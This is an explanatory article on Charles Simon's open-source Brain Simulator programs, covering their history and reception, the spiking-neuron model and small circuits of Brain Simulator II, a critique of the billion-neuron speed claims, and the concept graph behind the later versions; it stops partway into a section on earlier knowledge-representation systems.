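# Charles Simon's Brain Simulator and the case for modeling neurons to reach artificial general intelligence

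## What Brain Simulator is, where it came from and who has used it

Brain Simulator is a series of free, open-source programs by the engineer Charles Simon. Their purpose is to find designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by copying what brains do. AGI means AI able to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. In Brain Simulator II, the user connects simulated nerve cells on the screen, sets the strength of each connection and watches which cells fire. Its successors, Brain Simulator III and Brain Simulator Thought, instead work mainly with a graph of concepts and the relations between them.

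Simon trained in electrical engineering and computer science and founded Vectron Graphics, an early computer-aided design company, where he worked on software for laying out printed circuit boards. He later developed one of the first paperless electroencephalographs (EEGs), machines that record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, along with software for tests of hearing and of nerve conduction in the hand. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning, Simon traced Brain Simulator to this medical work, which had made him curious about how neurons work and what they are good for. His circuit design work also influenced the program, which he likened to a digital logic simulator, a tool engineers use to check a circuit before they build it, but with neurons in place of logic components.

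### Neurons, perceptrons and AGI

A neuron is a nerve cell. Incoming signals add to its electrical charge, and when the charge passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, which is a brief all-or-nothing pulse. The spike travels down the cell's output fiber, the axon, to the synapses, its junctions with other neurons. Each synapse has a weight, which is the amount of charge that one spike adds to or takes from the receiving neuron. After a spike, the neuron needs a few milliseconds to recover. Simon puts the top rate at about 250 spikes a second.

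Standard machine learning uses a different artificial neuron, the perceptron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A perceptron outputs a number, often a finely graded one, and does not use the timing of pulses. A network of perceptrons learns by changing its weights, usually through backpropagation. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and works backward through the layers to compute how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with many examples.

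AGI is a looser term than either of these. The definition above is close to the one in Simon's press releases. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) uses a less demanding definition, AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Simon's own examples are often even more modest. In *Introducing Brain Simulator II* (2020), he pointed to abilities that any three-year-old has, such as understanding that objects persist, that causes have effects and that time passes.

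### Versions, from 1988 to 2026

The first Brain Simulator dates from 1988 and could handle 1,200 neurons. Simon said on the podcast that this was enough to play with but too few for much calculation. He put the program aside, then began Brain Simulator II in 2017, by his recollection, because desktop computers could by then hold far larger networks.

FutureAI announced Brain Simulator II on August 21, 2019, in a press release titled *Brain Simulator II Technology Comes to Life* (2019). Simon had founded the company to try out the ideas in his 2018 book, *Will Computers Revolt?* FutureAI promised a first version by the end of the year and invited outside developers to join in. It launched the software on April 22, 2020, and AIwire (2020) carried the notice. By then the software had more than 20 types of module (ordinary program code attached to groups of neurons) and a simulated character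 named Sallie who moved about in a virtual world.

Version 1.0 came out in May 2021 with a companion book. In PRWeb's *AI Expert Charles Simon Publishes Guide for Creating Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), Simon said of the timing that the software was now robust enough to need a full explanation. A second press release two weeks later (PRWeb, 2021) advertised a faster neuron engine, a way to split one network across several computers, and more than 50 modules and applications. In it, Simon also predicted that true AGI would arrive by the end of the decade.

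The next three years are harder to follow, partly because FutureAI's status is unclear. Soon after Brain Simulator II launched, Simon said in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon, CEO and Founder, FutureAI* that a not-for-profit development company was the best way to pursue such long-term questions. The programmer Ciro Santilli, who keeps notes on AGI projects on a personal website, understood, however, that FutureAI was not a nonprofit. Santilli found this "particularly concerning" because it was hard to see how the company would make money, and recorded that it raised $2 million in 2022, a sum no second source confirms. On the podcast, Simon said the company was building on the open-source program and working on robotics, speech recognition and finding routes by landmarks.

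Some of that work seems to have stayed private. In an early notice to users in *BrainSim3*, Simon called Brain Simulator III a migration from "a much larger commercial endeavor". He warned newcomers to ask before editing the code, because whatever they wanted to add had probably been written already but not yet moved over. Sallie was among the things still to be moved. The public code in those months was therefore only part of what Simon's company had built, and there is no public measure of how large a part.

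Brain Simulator III was launched publicly on April 2, 2024, along with a new nonprofit to look after it. The Future AI Society (2024) described itself as a member-supported organization based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that operates entirely online and offers free and paid memberships. It holds regular development meetings that anyone can join. The project's stated aim had also narrowed. In 2020 and 2021, FutureAI described an end-to-end AGI system with vision, hearing, planning and imagination, while the front page of the later code repository, Future AI Society's *BrainSim3*, gives the aim as adding common sense to AI. The project now centers on the Universal Knowledge Store, Simon's graph of concepts, which had been one module among many in Brain Simulator II. In its early notice, the Society still looked forward to bringing "AGI to life", so it had not dropped the larger ambition.

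Brain Simulator Thought followed in 2026 with a reworked version of the same graph. In a March 2026 copy of the repository page, Future AI Society's *Brain Simulator Thought*, the developers said the initial upload was still in progress and listed testing and documentation as open items. They had published no packaged release. Web and news searches turned up no later version.

The company GoodAI prototyped its own AI designs on an unrelated platform that is also called *Brain Simulator*. The two are easy to confuse because both come from people pursuing general AI, both use the programming language C#, and both let users assemble a simulated brain from modules. GoodAI's program needs an NVIDIA graphics card, and its demonstrations include an agent that learns to play the video game Breakout. According to the index Ecosyste.ms, its code repository was created in July 2015 and last changed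 in April 2017, more than two years before Simon announced Brain Simulator II.

### Who has taken it up

Simon's organizations have described a growing following without giving figures. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon of FutureAI, Brain Simulator II* (2021), Simon said the development community was expanding. Three years later the Future AI Society reported a growing membership across continents. The press release for the companion book quoted André Slabber, identified only as an AGI developer, who found the book easy to read and the software "the product of continuous improvement". His praise counts for little as outside opinion because Simon issued the release, and it does not explain how the two knew each other.

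The project's one appearance in the research literature is *New Brain Simulator II Open-Source Software* (Simon, 2020), a short paper for the 2020 conference on artificial general intelligence, AGI-20, which Springer published in the proceedings. The abstract describes the program as a combination of spiking neural networks and symbolic AI, the older style of AI that works with explicit symbols and rules. According to the abstract, the program can run large arrays of simple neurons, let a virtual entity move about with binocular vision and touch, and merge those senses with spoken input. The abstract announces a tool, which is ordinary for a conference paper, but it contains no measurements or comparisons with other systems, so a reader who wants to know how well the tool works will need other evidence. The video site Underline's *Charles Simon* page shows one view for the recorded talk,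 which probably undercounts the audience because people who attended the conference need not have watched the recording.

Two searches of arXiv, one of news reports and several of the wider web found no paper that cites Simon's and no independent study that uses the program. The searches did not include Google Scholar, the most likely place to find a stray citation, so a few may exist. Still, because Brain Simulator is meant as an experimental toolkit, the lack of published experiments by other people is the most important fact about its reception. Simon told the podcast's audience of machine-learning practitioners that the program lacks the immediate practical application of most machine-learning systems, and he recommended it to people curious about how neurons learn and store information.

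Fitzgerald and colleagues, writing for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, included Brain Simulator II among the 72 active AGI projects they identified worldwide in 2020, only months after its launch. They kept a separate list for projects that professed an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Being counted as active is a modest distinction, because the survey was meant to cover every active project, however small, and Fitzgerald and colleagues left the question of which technical approaches were viable to future research.

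Two years later, Simon was one of six keynote speakers at the same conference series' August 2022 meeting in Seattle, according to AGI Conference's *AGI-22*. The others were the AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the entrepreneur Rachel St. Clair and a robot called Sophia. Simon gave his keynote, "Creating an AGI", on the Sunday, which was set aside for a general audience and less technical talks. He also ran a four-hour workshop on Brain Simulator II, where, according to the conference page, participants with a Windows laptop could download the program and follow along. FutureAI sponsored the meeting. Small conferences often depend on such support, and it doesn't make the invitation improper, but the keynote is weaker evidence of esteem than it would otherwise be.

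In the podcast interview of the same year, hosts Michael Burke and Ben Wilson, who work in machine learning, asked Simon how the brain might store knowledge, how one would train such a system, and whether his graph could be joined to existing neural networks for vision and speech. One of them called it probably his favorite episode so far, and Burke ended by pointing listeners to the software for first-hand experience. The hosts were enthusiastic about the ideas but did not try the program during the interview.

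Most of the trade coverage comes from Simon's side. AIwire credited its launch story to FutureAI. Novus Light's *Brain Simulator II*, about a test with one billion simulated neurons on a desktop computer, reads like a press release. It quotes only Simon, repeats the forecast of AGI by the end of the decade and closes with an invitation to follow him on Twitter. Simon wrote the introduction on the data-science site KDnuggets. He also wrote an August 2020 article on a site of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, in which he called for a frank discussion of the goals and risks of AGI (Simon, 2020). These pieces are useful for dates and for what the developers believed they had achieved, but they are not independent endorsements.

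Outside commentary on the software amounts to a few sentences. Michelle Anne Schingler, reviewing the second edition of Simon's book *Will Computers Revolt?* for Foreword Reviews, called Brain Simulator "complex and intriguing". The magazine disclosed that the publisher had paid a small fee for the review. Santilli was blunter in his notes. He could not decide whether the people at FutureAI were serious, and the enterprise sometimes felt "scammy" to him and sometimes "fun and right". He thought Simon was good at explaining how natural neurons differ from artificial ones, and in a separate note on a demonstration video, he called the neuron viewer and editor "kind of cool".

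Santilli's one technical doubt was whether some parts of a brain would be easier to write, and faster to run, as ordinary code. In the 2021 interview, Simon gave much the same reason for having modules. He said that a processor does some jobs far more efficiently than neurons can, and that for others, such as judging depth with two eyes, trigonometry works while nobody knows how the brain does it. If the two disagree, it is over how much is left for the simulated neurons to do once modules handle such jobs.

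A few programmers have forked the code, meaning they copied it in order to change it. The most ambitious known fork is *BrainSimY*, by the GitHub user Yousifus, who wants to connect Simon's knowledge store to large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. In this design, the language model proposes an answer, which is then checked against the store. Each side also gives a confidence score, and the comparison is meant to catch invented facts. Yousifus lists the first phase, a working bridge between the two, as complete and the second as in progress. A third phase, with lasting digital characters that pursue their own goals, is planned. The page offers no packaged release or test results. BrainSimY starts from Brain Simulator III, and its roadmap covers only the knowledge store and the language models, not the spiking neurons of the earlier program.

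## How Brain Simulator II models neurons and modules

At its lowest level, Brain Simulator II is an array of "integrate and fire" neurons, which add up charge until they fire. In his introduction to the program, Simon said that users can choose other models for groups of neurons, and that adding a new model usually takes only a few lines of code.

### The neuron and its update

Simon set out the rules in 2022, in a series of articles comparing the brain with machine learning. In KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 5* (2022), he uses "charge" for the voltage across a neuron's membrane and scales it so that the resting level is 0 and the threshold is 1. A neuron then works like this:

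1. When a spike arrives, the neuron adds the weight of that synapse to its charge. A negative weight lowers the charge.
2. If the charge reaches 1, the neuron fires and sends a spike to every neuron it connects to.
3. The charge goes back to 0.
4. For about 4 milliseconds, the refractory period, the neuron ignores all incoming spikes and cannot fire.

A more realistic version adds leak, the gradual loss of charge from a neuron that has not fired. Simon's articles give no formula for it. The usual choice is exponential decay, which appears in BindsNET's *Neural model specifications*, the documentation of a separate software library for spiking networks. On Simon's scale, the formula becomes:

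new charge = old charge × e^(−Δt/τ) + incoming weights

Here Δt is the length of one simulation step, and τ is the time constant, the time the charge takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

When a program applies these rules to many neurons, the order of updates can change the result. Suppose neuron A has just fired, A connects to B, and B connects to C, both with weights of 1. If the program updates B before C, B fires and C receives the spike in the same step. If it updates C first, the signal takes two steps to reach C. On a processor that handles many neurons at once, the result could change from run to run.

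Brain Simulator II avoids this by keeping two values for each neuron, as Simon explains in KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 3*. In the first phase, the program computes every neuron's current value using only the previous values of its inputs. In the second phase, it copies the current values over the previous ones, which slows the program somewhat. As a result, a signal crosses exactly one synapse per step, regardless of the order in which the program processes the neurons.

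Simon gets the speed back from the spikes. A perceptron always has a value, so a conventional program multiplies that value by every outgoing weight in every cycle. A spiking neuron that has not fired sends nothing, and the program can skip its synapses. If the average neuron fires once every two seconds and a step lasts 4 milliseconds, only one neuron in 500 fires in a given step. (Leak still lowers the charge of the other 499, but a program can work out the loss when the next spike arrives.)

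Simon also favors storing, for each neuron, a list of only the synapses it uses. Ten layers of 1,000 neurons, each fully connected to the next, need 9 million synapses. If any neuron may connect to any other, the number of possible synapses rises to 100 million, most of them unused. Simon concedes that graphics processors, which provide much of machine learning's speed, handle short lists and branching code badly. A spiking network that skips 499 out of 500 neurons is therefore not 500 times faster than a conventional network running on graphics processors.

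### Circuits of a few neurons

The simplest useful circuit is a single synapse with a weight of 0.25. Successive spikes raise the target's charge to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so it fires on every fourth spike. Simon shows this circuit in KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part Two* and extends it in *Machine Learning is Not Like Your Brain Part Seven*. A weight of 0.2 divides the rate by five. Any weight from 0.5 up to just under 1 divides it by two, so the exact value hardly matters, which helps if real synapses are imprecise. Simon knows of no easy way to increase the rate, for example from one spike every 20 milliseconds to one every 10.

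The output of a second circuit depends on the order of its inputs, which have weights of 0.5 and −0.5. If they alternate, the charge goes 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, and the target never fires. If the positive input fires twice before the negative one does, the charge goes 0.5, 1, and the target fires. In both cases, each input fires at half its maximum rate, so a perceptron that receives those rates computes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0. Simon concludes that neither model can reliably replace the other. That is true of a single unit that receives rates, but a perceptron network could distinguish the two orders if it received each time slot as a separate input.

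A neuron whose charge leaks can detect how fast another neuron is firing. If the synapse between them has a weight of 0.9, one spike is not enough to fire the target, and a second spike fires it only if a charge of at least 0.1 remains from the first. If the leak is exponential, the charge falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in τ × ln 9, or about 2.2 time constants. With BindsNET's default time constant of 100 milliseconds, that is 220 milliseconds, so the target fires on every second spike once the source exceeds about 4.5 spikes a second. The cutoff is not perfectly sharp, because in a long train of spikes with gaps between about 2.2 and 2.3 time constants, leftover charge builds up and the target fires on the third spike or later. The neuron also responds to every rate above its cutoff, so measuring a rate takes a cluster of neurons with different cutoffs, one for each level.

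With the same numbers, four neurons can form a one-bit memory. Simon labels them Set, Bit, Read and Reset. Bit stores the value as a charge, and a charge of 0.1 or more counts as a 1. To write a 1, Set fires and adds 0.9 to Bit's charge. To read the value, Read fires and adds another 0.9, which makes Bit fire if it held a 1. Bit's spike also triggers Set, which writes the 1 back. Simon compares this to a computer's dynamic memory, which loses its contents unless the machine keeps refreshing them. Each further bit needs its own Set and Bit but can share Read and Reset, so a byte takes 18 neurons.

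The circuit needs more care than Simon's short description suggests. Reading a 0 leaves a charge of 0.9 in Bit, so the next read would return a 1 unless Reset clears the charge first or it leaks away. Set's refresh must also arrive after Bit's refractory period ends, or it will have no effect.

The first-arrival detector, which Simon offers as an explanation of how people locate sounds, has a deeper problem. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear about half a millisecond early, and people can detect differences as small as 10 microseconds. In the circuit, both ears connect to the same target neuron, one through a synapse of weight 1 and the other through a synapse of weight −1. If the positive spike comes first, the target fires. If the negative spike comes first, it lowers the target's charge to −1, so the positive spike only raises it to 0 and the target doesn't fire.

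This works only if the charge can fall below rest, but in Part 5 of the same series Simon writes that the charge cannot go below 0 and that a neuron at 0 does not respond to negative signals. Under that rule, the early negative spike has no effect, the positive spike fires the target, and the detector produces the same result in either order. Real neurons can drop below their resting voltage, so the detector is closer to biology than the rule is. But removing the floor would disrupt the order circuit. If its pattern of two positive and two negative spikes repeated, the negative spikes would leave a deficit that the next positive spikes would have to fill, and the target would fire once and then go quiet unless the deficit leaked away in time. It is unclear from Simon's articles which rule the software follows.

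In KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 4* (2022), Simon notes that noise in the brain can shift a spike by as much as a millisecond, twice the longest delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. A single such detector would often be wrong, so a brain would presumably have to pool many. A simulation can leave out the noise, but it treats spikes that arrive in the same step as simultaneous. To separate arrivals 10 microseconds apart, it would need 400 steps for every refractory period.

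### The editor and the modules

Users build and watch such circuits in a visual editor. A neuron's color shows its charge, and a synapse's color shows its weight, with black for negative weights. Simon's on-screen example compares the firing rates of two neurons. A similar circuit in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, could mark the boundary between two areas of different colors. Users can start from an empty network or take parts from a library, and they can inspect and change the network while it runs. For version 1.0, the developers made it easier to repeat a small cluster many times. According to PRWeb's *Brain Simulator II v1.0 Release Adds Features to Speed Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), they reasoned that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of the thinking, must consist of simple clusters and general rules for connecting them,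 because only a small fraction of human DNA goes into building it.

Wiring neurons by hand soon becomes laborious, so the program has modules for larger jobs. Modules can be written in any language that works with Microsoft's .NET platform, according to AIwire's *FutureAI Launches Brain Simulator II* (2020). A module's code can do whatever its author wants with the neurons in its cluster. Simon says modules often loop through the neurons in a cluster, either doing something to each or searching for the best match when no exact match exists. A brain could run this search in all the neurons at once. He hoped these loops would point to a small set of general algorithms.

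Some modules supply senses and others carry out actions. In 2019, FutureAI listed modules for capturing video from a camera, recognizing and producing speech, and driving a small robot with one gripper. Two- and three-dimensional simulators with touch, vision, collisions, smells and temperature could replace the real world, so developers could repeat a test under identical conditions. Another module, the "entity", controlled and balanced the rest.

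### Sallie

The simulated character Sallie combines these modules. Sallie has binocular vision, touch, smell and hearing, and the program merges the input from these senses into one internal model of the surroundings.

In a maze, the program records each experience as a triple: the landmark Sallie was at, the turn it took and the place it reached. Later it can look up the turns that lead to a goal Sallie has already visited. It recognizes a landmark from any angle and corrects Sallie's estimated position there, so small errors don't accumulate. By August 2020, the program handled pushing objects the same way. A push at the center of an object moves it, and a push to one side also rotates it. The program stores where Sallie pushed and what happened, then uses that record to move the object to a target. In AI Time Journal's *Charles Simon on Brain Simulator II, GPT-3 and AGI* (2020), Simon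 called this a first step toward understanding cause and effect. The step is small because the program looks up the results of earlier pushes, and the interview doesn't mention a test with an unfamiliar kind of object.

Sallie begins learning speech with semi-random syllables, like a baby's babble, and hears a continuous stream of them. Over time the program picks out recurring sequences of syllables as words, and sequences of words as phrases. In Simon's example, it receives the unbroken sounds "mɑmiændædi" (mommy and daddy) and matches them to a phrase made of three learned words. The knowledge store held no information about language beforehand. Another addition, from 2021, lets the program recognize a shape at any size, position or angle. It stores a letter B, for instance, as a set of straight and curved segments and the relations between them, such as which ones touch.

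Most of Sallie's abilities came from ordinary code. Simon said in a 2020 interview that his team wrote C# modules to store experience triples, landmarks and phrases, so that Sallie's simulated brain did not have to work out how. He called these modules shortcuts and justified them by saying that nobody wants to wait three years for a system to acquire the abilities of a three-year-old. Sallie relies on them to run mazes, push objects and learn phrases. Trigonometry handles both depth perception and the tracking of objects behind Sallie. Simon thinks the brain does this tracking with vast arrays of grid cells (neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around). It is less clear how the program recognizes shapes, because Simon described in AI Time Journal what it stores but not whether neurons or code do the matching.

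In these demonstrations, Sallie learned particular turns, words and pushes from its own experience, using mechanisms that programmers supplied for storing and finding them. The demonstrations show what the modules can do, but Simon's published accounts do not credit any of Sallie's abilities to a circuit of spiking neurons alone. The circuits show that a few neurons can compare rates or hold a bit. Nobody has published a demonstration in which a behavior such as finding the way through a maze runs entirely in simulated neurons. Simon said in 2020 that it was an open question whether all the shortcuts would merge into something like general intelligence.

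### The billion-neuron test

Sallie's world had only a few kinds of objects and a few words, so by Simon's account it put little load on the computer. The neuron engine could handle much more. In August 2020, FutureAI announced that the program had run one billion neurons and processed three billion synapses a second on a machine with an AMD Ryzen Threadripper 3990X processor and 128 gigabytes of memory (PR Newswire, *Artificial Intelligence System Tops One Billion Neurons on a Desktop Computer*, 2020). Simon said, "This machine exceeds the processing performance of the human neocortex."

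The figures come only from the company. eeNews Embedded's *Brain simulator AI platform processes 3 billion synapses/s* repeated them, with attribution to FutureAI, but did not test them. They are technically plausible. Simon later reported a similar speed, 2.5 billion synapses a second, on a desktop computer with 16 cores, whereas the Threadripper has 64. Either the software had improved in the meantime or extra cores do not help it much.

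Memory limits what the test can show. Divided among a billion neurons, 128 gigabytes comes to about 128 bytes each, which must hold both the neuron's own data and its synapses. Identifying one target among a billion takes about four bytes. If the weight takes another four, each neuron can have at most 16 synapses. Simon estimates 10,000 per neuron in the neocortex. The announcement did not give the number of synapses in the test network or report any task that the network performed.

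The claim about speed is harder to defend. Simon puts the neocortex at 16 billion neurons and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which would fill 160 terabytes at one byte each. In KDnuggets' *Efficiency Spells the Difference Between Biological Neurons and Their Artificial Counterparts*, he divides the brain's energy use by the energy cost of a spike and concludes that the average neuron fires once every two seconds. Simulating the neocortex in real time would then require:

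1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.5 spikes per second = 8 × 10¹³ synapses per second

That is roughly 27,000 times the speed FutureAI reported. The two-second figure is an average for the whole brain. The announcement used one spike every six seconds for the neocortex alone, which lowers the shortfall to a factor of about 9,000.

Simon replies that most synapses don't need simulating. The announcement described them as either redundant or "synapses-in-waiting", connections with almost no weight that the brain keeps ready for storing new memories. By its estimate, the desktop machine ranged from more capable than the neocortex to perhaps a hundred times slower, depending on how many synapses are counted, and a few racks of servers could make up the difference.

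This is reasonable, since a brain may have to grow its spare connections in advance, while a program can create one when it is needed. But at one spike per neuron every six seconds, the neocortex produces about 2.7 billion spikes a second, so a machine that processes three billion synapses a second keeps pace only if each neuron has about one synapse that matters. Even the pessimistic end of FutureAI's range, a hundred times slower, allows for only about 110 synapses per neuron, so nearly 99% of them would have to be dispensable. Simon offers no measurement of the share that is. He also compared the processor's nearly 40 billion transistors with the brain's much slower neurons, but this doesn't strengthen his case, because the figure of three billion synapses a second already includes the work of all those transistors.

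The version 1.0 announcement's claim that as few as 160 networked servers might emulate the full neocortex rests on the same assumption. At 2.5 billion synapses per second each, the servers would process 4 × 10¹¹ synapses per second, enough for about 150 synapses per neuron at the six-second rate and 50 at the two-second rate. This estimate also assumes that the servers lose no time exchanging spikes. Simon acknowledged in 2020 that connections between distant neurons could seriously slow such a system, though he expected the overwhelming majority of connections to be local.

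Intel reports that Hala Point, a research machine built from spike-based chips, can process more than 380 trillion synapses a second. That is over 120,000 times the speed of Simon's desktop test and more than the 8 × 10¹³ that his figures require. Storage is now the tighter limit. According to eeNews Europe's *Intel breaks a billion neurons for world's largest neuromorphic computing system*, Hala Point holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 111 synapses per neuron. Its synapse count is less than a thousandth of Simon's total for the neocortex.

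## How the later versions represent knowledge as a graph

The Universal Knowledge Store (UKS) holds a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. In FutureAI's *Critical New Aspect of Biological Plausibility in Computers* (2020), when the UKS was still a module of Brain Simulator II, Simon said it could store every kind of information in the connections between its neurons, as a brain does. The later programs still use the graph but no longer build it from neurons. Simon justifies this by saying that one node stands for a cluster of neurons and one link for several synapses.

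### A small graph made of neurons

Simon described the neural version in a second conference paper, *A Biologically Plausible Graph Structure for AGI*. AGI-22 accepted the paper as a poster (AGI Society, *Accepted Posters*, 2022), and it appeared in the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2023).

His example has three nodes, Blue, Red and Color. The network should answer "What is blue?" (a color) and "What are some colors?" (blue and red). With one neuron per node, a synapse of weight 1 from Blue to Color answers the first question. But a synapse carries signals in only one direction, so answering the second question requires another synapse from Color back to Blue. The Blue and Color neurons then keep setting each other off endlessly.

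Simon's solution is to give every node several neurons and to add control neurons that all the nodes share, one for each kind of question. To find the parent of Blue:

1. Blue fires and adds 0.9 to the charge of its own "parent" neuron, which is not quite enough to fire it.
2. The shared Parent control neuron fires and adds 0.9 to the "parent" neuron of every node. Only Blue's passes the threshold of 1.
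3. Blue's "parent" neuron fires, and its spike sets off Color.

The neurons leak quickly, so the two signals must arrive close together. Likewise, firing Color and then the Child control neuron makes Blue and Red fire. Another control neuron, Recur, turns an answer into the next query, so the network can search for the parent of a parent.

The network stores facts in the synapses between nodes. Each synapse follows a Hebbian rule, so it gets stronger when the receiving neuron fires just after the sending one. To store a fact, the network fires the right neurons repeatedly until the synapse is strong enough. It must store the reverse fact, that the colors include blue, in a separate operation.

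With a few bits of short-term memory, each node takes eight neurons, and some extra link types bring that to 11. The neocortex's 16 billion neurons would then allow at most 1.45 billion nodes. Simon lowers the figure to between 10 and 200 million, because a real brain would need spare neurons and also uses the neocortex for other things. His guess of a hundred neurons per node gives 160 million. He concludes that a powerful desktop computer could conceivably hold and search a graph of that size.

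In the paper, Simon answered "Yes and no" to whether the circuit is biologically plausible. Losing one neuron or synapse can erase a memory, the control signals come from outside the circuit (he suggests the hippocampus), and neuroscientists have found no such orderly structure in the brain. The design is therefore good evidence that simple spiking neurons could hold a small graph, but hardly any evidence that brains do it this way.

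Simon later became more confident. In the paper, he suggested that cortical columns, groups of neurons that repeat across the neocortex, might be the nodes, based "solely" on their repeating pattern and suitable size. In a later video, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *From Dogs to Consciousness*, he said that the columns are "likely" the nodes and that a graph is the only possible model of human knowledge. His evidence was mostly everyday behavior. People can recall that Fido has fur and which of their pets have fur. They can learn a new fact from hearing it once and apply what they know about dogs to a dog they have just met, all within a fraction of a second.

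Those observations fit a graph, but they would also fit a brain that spreads each concept over many neurons and reuses those neurons for other concepts, as long as it could answer the same questions. *Why The Human Brain Must Be A Graph* (2025), a written version of the argument, also repeats FutureAI's earlier point that DNA is too limited to build a brain except from repeated clusters. That is a reason to expect repeated clusters, but each cluster need not represent a concept.

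Brain Simulator II could build the graph out of simulated neurons and show them firing, but this became unwieldy beyond a few dozen nodes, so Simon gave up the neurons. By November 2022, he was pursuing a "self-adaptive graph structure" that, he wrote in KDnuggets' *The Inescapable Conclusion*, "has been shown to be possible in neurons". He cited no demonstration, but presumably meant the circuit described above.

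The later programs model neurons only by analogy, and Simon calls the analogy between a node and a neuron "very loose" in his paper. A node in the UKS can carry a value, such as the spelling of a word as a text string. Neurons cannot store text, so a brain would need a sequence of links to nodes for the letters, each with further links to its strokes and sounds. Simon concedes that such values make the model less biologically plausible. The project's pages for Brain Simulator III and Brain Simulator Thought mention no charges, thresholds or spikes. *Enhanced Knowledge Graphs*, a 2025 blog post about Simon's work, still likens the UKS to a spiking neural network, because a node's meaning lies in its connections and the labels are only for human readers. The comparison is fair but limited, since the same could be true of a graph on paper.

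### Things, Thoughts and links

Each node in Brain Simulator III is a Thing, which can stand for an object, a word, a color or an action. A Relationship joins a source Thing to a target Thing and has a type, such as "is-a". The type is also a Thing, so users can add new kinds of relation. Each Relationship has a weight that represents confidence in its truth. A Clause joins one Relationship to another, which lets the program store facts that hold only under some condition.

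In Brain Simulator Thought, Things become Thoughts and Relationships become Links. A Link refers to three Thoughts: where it starts, what type it is and where it ends. Because a Link is itself a Thought, it can have attributes of its own. Most Links have no order, but a Sequence is an ordered set of Links that can represent the letters of a word or the steps of an action. A ThoughtField is a group of connected Thoughts and Links large enough to reason with in some context. The program assembles it during perception, search and learning.

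Before adding new information, Brain Simulator Thought searches for structures that are equivalent to it or compete with it. The Future AI Society describes learning as a four-stage cycle: capture, compete, consolidate and prune. Judging by the names, the program presumably takes in new information, compares it with competing versions, merges what survives and deletes what it no longer needs. But the Society's page gives no rule for which version wins or when to delete the loser, and those rules would determine what the program learns.

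"Node" and "link" will do for both versions from here on.

### Fido and Tripper

The project's own example involves two dogs, one of them with three legs:

- dog → has → 4 legs
- Fido → is-a → dog
- Tripper → is-a → dog
- Tripper → has → 3 legs
- [Fido → plays → outside] → IF → [weather → is → sunny]

Users of Brain Simulator III enter such statements in one dialog box and ask questions in another, according to *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding*, a first-person account of the project from September 2025. If a user asks how many legs Fido has, the program finds no link about legs on Fido's node, so it follows the is-a link to dog and finds four. Tripper's node has its own link to three legs, which overrides the four it would otherwise inherit, but Tripper still inherits everything else about dogs.

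To apply the override, the program must recognize that "has 3 legs" and "has 4 legs" give conflicting values for the same attribute. "Has fur" conflicts with neither, although all three links are of the type "has". The published description of the override leaves out how the program tells the difference.

The program can also search from a property to the things that have it. To list the pets with four legs, it has to start from "4 legs", go back to dog, go down to the individual dogs and leave out Tripper. This takes more work than looking up Fido, because any member of the class might be an exception.

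The last statement makes one link depend on another. Fido plays outside if the graph contains the fact that the weather is sunny. In a similar example about frisbee, *Enhanced Knowledge Graphs* adds that Fido cannot play when the weather isn't sunny. This treats "if" as "only if", whereas in ordinary logic the rule doesn't determine what Fido does when it isn't sunny.

Inheritance saves a lot of storage when members have much in common. Take 1,000 dogs with 20 shared attributes. Storing every attribute on every dog takes

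1,000 × 20 = 20,000 links.

Storing the attributes once, on the dog node, and joining each dog to that node takes

20 + 1,000 = 1,020 links,

which is about 95% fewer. Each exception costs one more link. The saving shrinks if the dogs also have facts of their own. With 20 individual facts per dog, the totals are 40,000 and 21,020 links, a saving of about 47%.

New information about dogs, correct or not, also applies immediately to every dog in the graph. Simon's example is that anyone who hears that dogs typically have 18 toes will immediately assume that Fido does.

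### How agents edit the graph

In Simon's design, small background processes called agents move shared attributes to the dog node. He suggests that in the brain this may happen during sleep. If Fido, Rover and Spot each have a link to "tail", an agent adds the link to dog and removes it from the three individuals. When the program later adds Rex as a dog, Rex inherits the link to "tail" from the dog node.

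Other agents create classes. In InfoCaptor's transcript, Simon describes how one finds that a guitar, a violin and a ukulele all have strings, necks and tuning pegs. It creates a subclass of musical instruments for the three and moves their common attributes to it. The subclass can get the name "stringed instruments" later. Further agents create individual members of a class, such as "my guitar", and prune stale information.

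In his accounts, Simon doesn't specify how many examples an agent needs before it generalizes, or explain how it tells a typical attribute from a coincidence. If Fido, Rover and Spot all wore red collars, an agent that generalized from three examples would conclude that dogs wear red collars.

Deleting the individual links also means that the graph no longer distinguishes Fido, whose tail somebody saw, from Rex, whose tail the program assumed. If an agent later removes the tail attribute from dog, Fido loses it too. Brain Simulator Thought may avoid this problem because it can record single occurrences as Events and link them into Traces, which the Future AI Society intends partly to track where knowledge came from. The Society doesn't explain on the page whether the agents use these records.

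It is also unclear how many of these agents exist as working code. Simon says in the video that Brain Simulator III "already implements many of the features" he describes, but he does not list them. In a learning demonstration, the earlier UKS received shapes along with sentences such as "This is a red square near a blue triangle," and learned to associate "red" and "blue" with hue, "square" and "triangle" with the number of corners, and "near" with distance. Simon's paper reports that this took "a very small number of samples" but gives neither the number nor an error rate.

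### Earlier systems and the Nixon diamond

On its page for Brain Simulator III, the Future AI Society calls the combination of inheritance and exceptions "a huge step forward in efficiency" and describes the project as "leapfrogging other AI technologies". Both claims are hard to reconcile with the history of AI.

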